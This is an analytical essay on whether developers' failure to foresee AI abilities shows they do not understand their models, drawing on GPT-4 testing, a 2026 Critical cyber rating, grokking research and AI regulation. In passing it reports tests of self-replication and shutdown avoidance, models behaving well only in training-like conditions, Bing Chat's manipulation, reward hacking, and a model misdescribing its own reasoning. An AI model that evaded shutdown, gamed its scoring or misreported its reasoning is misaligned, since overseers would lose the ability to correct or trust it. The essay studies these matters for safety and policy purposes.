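OpenAI already knew about chain-of-thought prompting when it tested GPT-4, and used it for the GSM8K score in its technical report. It also developed its exam prompts on one set of exams and reported results on another, so it could search for prompts that worked well without tailoring them to the questions used for the reported results.

The same report includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and OpenAI's safety tests. According to the card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. During that time, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour.

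One of these groups, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The center connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was ineffective at these tasks.

OpenAI spent months looking for dangerous abilities in GPT-4, and at least some of its testers used the kind of prompts and tools that had revealed hidden skills in earlier models. The charge that companies released their models without checking what they could do therefore does not fit GPT-4. OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card after Harris and Raskin's talk but before the open letter.

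But the negative result showed only that one version of GPT-4 failed with one set of tools. The Alignment Research Center could not train the model further for the task, and it did not have the version OpenAI later released, which was better at solving problems.

General tests can also miss changes in particular skills. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions and found the two versions did equally well on average. If Slatton was right that this kind of training made the model worse at chess, a comparison of exam scores would not have shown it.

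### Estimating the upper limit in 2026

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra show how a developer can act on an uncertain result. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity risk as High or Critical if the model is capable enough. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High, but had never rated one of its models Critical.

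On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might be the first model with such capabilities. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert opinion, the company concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

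"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when a failed test proves so little. If OpenAI had waited for a clear demonstration, it would in effect have treated Astra as safe until somebody found the right prompt or tool. The drawback is that a company that acts on every suspicion will sometimes delay a harmless model.

In this case, OpenAI's own assessment confirmed the suspicion. On 1 September, after more tests, its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. It said that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

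A test of Astra's answers to written questions could not establish what it can do with a computer, a network and time to work. To estimate what a skilled attacker might achieve with the model, testers have to give it at least the tools such a person would have, and keep improving the prompts until further effort stops helping. Even then, developers trying to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities get only a higher lower bound.

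OpenAI found Astra's ability before releasing the model, whereas users found GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic after its release. But OpenAI knew what to look for, because its policy already listed cybersecurity as a danger and described what a Critical ability would look like. The AI Dungeon players who got GPT-3 to multiply were not working from such a list, and a list of dangers would not have included chess.

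Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. This helps prevent known kinds of misuse, and it limits how many people can look for better ways to use the features. It also means fewer outsiders can discover what OpenAI's own testers missed.

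## Whether failing to predict an ability shows a failure to understand

The critics of 2023 moved from surprising abilities to the conclusion that developers did not understand their models. Written out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers did not foresee these abilities.
2. Anyone who understands a system can foresee what it will do.
3. Therefore the developers did not understand the system.

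The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that nobody foresaw the abilities holds for GPT-3's arithmetic and, as far as anyone has shown, for PaLM's Bengali. It does not hold for GPT-4's average results on programming problems, which OpenAI forecast. The premise that someone who understands a system can foresee its abilities is less certain. It depends on what "understands" means, and on whether "a system" is a finished model or one that nobody has trained yet.

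### What Bowman and Yudkowsky said

Bowman (2023), who held posts at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave the most careful statement of the case in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. The paper describes views that he thought were fairly common among the people developing the models.

Bowman wrote that a company that trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can say little about what they will be or how to prepare for releasing them. He concluded from this that developers have little influence over which skills a model acquires. GPT-4 learned to program, as OpenAI presumably hoped, but early versions also seemed able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to work hard to remove that skill. He also concluded that developers don't know everything a model can do when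 they decide whether to release it, because no test can rule out a later discovery like chain-of-thought prompting.

The point about influence is slightly overstated, because developers can help a model learn a skill by adding practice material to its training data, as OpenAI did with mathematics for GPT-4. But they can't easily prevent it from learning skills they didn't think of.

Neither conclusion is about how a model works. Bowman argued separately that researchers did not understand this, because a large model has hundreds of billions of connections and, in early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily show "what kinds of knowledge, reasoning, or goals" it was using to produce an answer. He could have made the same argument even if developers had predicted every skill correctly.

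Yudkowsky argued more bluntly, in a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, that the open letter asked for too little. He wrote of the thresholds beyond human intelligence that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when". He also wrote that AI's abilities were advancing far faster than "understanding what the hell is going on inside those systems". According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said, "Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do."

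His reason was the way developers make the models. In the talk, he described them as huge matrices of numbers that people nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". In a conversation on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he said that AIs are "grown more than built". A bridge engineer chooses each part and can say what it is for, whereas a developer chooses a model's size, training text and training procedure, but the procedure sets the parameters, and the developer may have no idea what any of them does.

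This is a better argument than the one from failed predictions, because it gives a reason why developers would lack an explanation. But it shows only that training doesn't supply one, and researchers might still find one afterwards. Yudkowsky evidently saw some point in looking, since in *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* he praised a researcher for "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices". The audio was unclear, but a note on the transcript identifies the researcher as Chris Olah, who works on interpretability.

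Failed predictions can still be evidence of a failure to understand, even if they prove nothing on their own, and they are strongest when the model already exists. People who could tell from GPT-3's parameters how it worked would probably have noticed that it did better at sums when it wrote out the steps. OpenAI's paper on the model didn't report this, and hobbyists found it within weeks, which makes it less likely that OpenAI could explain how GPT-3 worked. OpenAI's failure to foresee three-digit addition before training GPT-3 is weaker evidence, because there were no parameters to examine yet.

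### Four kinds of knowledge

A developer can know at least four different things about a model, and Bowman's paper gives a separate verdict on each.

| Kind of knowledge | Question it answers | Bowman's verdict, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting loss | How well will the next model predict text? | Precise forecasts are possible |
| Forecasting abilities | Which tasks will the next model be able to do? | Largely impossible |
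| Explanation | What computation produced this answer? | No satisfactory technique |
| Control | Will the model behave as intended in new situations? | No reliable technique |

People can forecast something without being able to explain it. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years that they found in their records, without a physical theory of how the Moon moves. The scaling law that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss similarly didn't require knowledge of what was happening inside the models. So the forecast's success doesn't show that OpenAI understood GPT-4 in the sense that Bowman and Yudkowsky had in mind.

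Developers can also have some control over a model without being able to explain how it works. Bowman describes three methods: writing a suitable prompt, training the model on examples of good answers, and training it on people's ratings of its answers. None of them requires knowing what the parameters do. They work well enough to make useful products, but they can't guarantee that a model will behave properly in every situation.

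Bowman thought larger models were easier to control because they were better at picking up what their developers wanted. But he thought they were also better at recognising the circumstances of their training, which made control harder because they might learn to behave as expected only in those circumstances. He thought such problems had probably contributed to the manipulative behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the company had tested extensively before launch.

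Someone can understand a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere, but they can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next month.

A defender of the critics could reply that meteorologists know their forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow, and can say roughly how many days ahead a forecast is useful. This suggests a more modest premise, that people who understand a system know which parts of its behaviour they can predict. Developers in 2023 met that standard less well than meteorologists do. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict, but it had no general way to tell in advance which ones.

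### Explaining a sudden change after it happened

Researchers have almost completely explained a sudden new ability in a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37.

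There are 12,769 possible sums of this kind. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, making 40,000 passes through the same examples. The network soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low, which suggested that it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden, delayed success grokking.

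Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the finished network's parameters how it was adding. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by the other. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score made up of terms like this:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

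It needs several terms because a single term barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the term with k = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1, but gives 45 a score of 0.998. If all five terms count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made it considerably worse, while removing almost everything else improved it, cutting its loss by 70%. When they replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, its accuracy did not change.

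Once the researchers knew the method the network ended up using, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. They found that training had three phases.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
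| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms | Poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It loses the memorised answers | Suddenly very good |

Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so the penalty favoured it. Accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded, well after the network had developed the rotation method.

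*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That fairly describes the network before and after, but the transition inside it took thousands of passes. A better metric for the answers would not have shown this gradual change, because the loss on new sums also stayed high and then dropped suddenly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic results, by contrast, rescoring the answers was enough to show gradual progress.

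The study is a strong counterexample to the premise that understanding a network lets people predict its abilities. Nanda and colleagues could explain how the network added, but they wrote that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen. Their measures of hidden progress relied on the five frequencies, which they had found in the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures to predict the jump the first time the network was trained.

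Explaining a trained model is different from explaining the training that produces it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers had found two methods that transformers use for modular addition, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". How training leads to one or the other was still an open problem. The critics' premise does not distinguish between these two kinds of explanation. Even if OpenAI had fully explained every model it built before GPT-3, it might not have foreseen that GPT-3 would be able to add.

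The study also partly supports the critics. Explaining how one small network did one kind of sum took a great deal of work by hand, and Nanda and colleagues said that their measures would not apply to other tasks. Nobody had come close to explaining GPT-4 in the same way.

### Schaeffer's reassurance

The opposing view was that the worry about unpredictable models rested on a mistake. The Stanford HAI article reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps put "to bed" the concern that a bigger model might turn out to be "a completely unpredictable and potentially malevolent actor". It quoted him as saying that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The article went further and told readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident.

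If every test score rose smoothly as models grew, developers who tracked the scores could make better forecasts. They would also have some time to prepare before a dangerous skill became reliable. However, the Stanford preprint did not show that anyone could make such forecasts in practice.

Even if scores improved smoothly as models grew, they wouldn't explain how a model works. Token edit distance shows that larger GPT-3 models got fewer digits wrong in sums, but not whether the largest model carried digits, used rotations or used a method unknown to mathematicians.

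Smooth scores are also weak evidence that developers can control a model. Suppose three successive models find 20%, 40% and 60% of the security flaws in a set of test programs. Their developer can reasonably expect the next model to find about 80%. But these figures don't indicate whether that model will attack a computer nobody asked it to touch. Whether a model is "malevolent" depends on how it uses its skills, and the preprint measured only the skills.

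A model's behaviour can also change at a different rate from its ability. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues found that enlarging a model by as little as 30% can lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. A developer who saw only gradual gains in ability could miss such a change.

The open letter had complained of "unpredictable black-box models". Schaeffer's argument addresses the word "unpredictable" and leaves "black-box" untouched.

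### What interpretability can explain

When Bowman wrote his paper, researchers had only what he called coarse tools for looking inside large models. They could test whether a model represented a few specific kinds of information. For instance, models that had learned a board game from lists of moves alone kept an internal record of the state of the board. Bowman expected any precise explanation of a large model's behaviour to be too complex for a person to understand.

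In 2025, Anthropic published a partial explanation of how one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates roughly how large the answer is. Another works out that the answer must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

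When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. This supports Bowman's warning that a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading, so testers can't rely on just asking it for an explanation.

This was a large advance on explaining a one-layer network that could only add. But it explained a simple skill that everyone already knew the model had, and Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

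Explanations of addition also differ between models. Nanda and colleagues' network used rotations. *Clustering and Alignment* describes work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers trained on longer sums process the digits in parallel, with different methods for different positions. Claude combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit. The tasks were not the same, so some variety is expected. Still, predicting a new model's skills from how earlier models worked would first require knowing which methods the new model was going to learn.

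Some 2026 research addresses this question more directly because it examines how skills form during training. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with attention are good evidence that they found why the skills they studied appeared suddenly. But their largest model had less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3. They also could not predict from a model's design when a skill would appear, because the timing depended on the random seed.

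These findings test the critics' conclusion more directly than any list of surprises does. Researchers had already explained a few small models by 2023, so Yudkowsky's "nobody understands" was too sweeping if it meant that they knew nothing about the inside of any model. It was close to the truth for the large models that companies were selling.

### From the critics' argument to government policy

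Within a few months, researchers were using the critics' observations to argue for regulation. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that the most capable models need special rules for three reasons, one of which they called the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they did not all endorse every claim.

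They argue that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and that a developer may not notice them before release. Rules that cover only sensitive uses of AI, such as policing, would then come too late, because the danger might come from a user nobody had thought to regulate. They therefore conclude that governments should set rules for developing models as well as for using them.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that improvements in AI are "often difficult to fully understand without intensive testing", but by "understand" they meant finding out what a model can do. Their case for testing doesn't require the premise that understanding how a model works lets researchers predict its abilities. It would be just as strong if researchers could explain every answer a model gave, as long as its abilities still surprised them.

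General anaesthetics are a precedent for regulating something without a full explanation of how it works. Doctors used them for well over a century without knowing exactly how they work, because experience and trials showed which doses were safe. Tests give less assurance about language models, since a new prompt or tool can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. An explanation of how a model works would therefore be more useful than one for anaesthetics, because it might reveal those abilities.

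AI companies had made similar admissions. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2023, a month before Harris and Raskin's talk, that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do.

Anderljung and colleagues did not think the Stanford preprint had removed the problem. They accepted that a smoother measure might help predict the score that matters, but said forecasters often can't know in advance which measure to choose. For instance, a wrong answer to a calculation might be "less wrong" because the number is close or because the model made only one mistake in the method, and measuring these two things could lead to different forecasts.

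Several proposed safety standards address the limits of forecasting. One is that before training a large model, a developer should experiment with small versions to predict what it will be able to do. Another is that after release, the developer should repeat a lighter version of its risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, in case users have found new ways to improve the model.

Developers should also avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next. Regulators could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. If the limit were fourfold and that model had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the next could use at most 8 × 10²⁵, or less if training methods had become more efficient. Such a limit would probably make surprises smaller, but it couldn't prevent them. LaMDA's arithmetic scores, for example, began to rise from near zero with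 only a little more than four times the compute.

The proposed rules were meant to cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, but according to the proposal, no rigorous method existed for identifying those models before they were trained. As a simple substitute, it suggested covering any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold might have to fall over time, because better training methods would allow smaller and smaller runs to produce the same abilities. The rule therefore relies on compute, which developers can plan precisely, because they cannot forecast the dangerous abilities that regulators care about.

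The same idea soon appeared elsewhere in the AI governance literature. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the "unexpected capabilities problem" first in a table of five challenges, in almost the same words. Anderljung and colleagues had used the problem mainly to argue for regulation, while this paper uses it to argue for changes inside companies.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The declaration attributed some of the risks of advanced AI to abilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This reverses the critics' inference by reasoning from a lack of understanding to the difficulty of prediction. It rests on a different premise, that people can seldom foresee what a system will do unless they understand it.

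It is doubtful that failing to predict an ability generally shows a failure to understand the model, since OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without being able to explain GPT-4. The declaration's claim is more plausible for a skill that small models lack completely, because there is no trend to extend and knowing how training produces skills might be the only basis for a forecast.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by international experts under Yoshua Bengio, says that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It lists these as separate difficulties and does not derive either from the other. It adds that tests before release don't reliably show how a model will perform in real use. Separating prediction from understanding is useful in practice, because government funding for better forecasting will not necessarily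 produce better explanations, and a company that can explain its current model may still be surprised by the next one.
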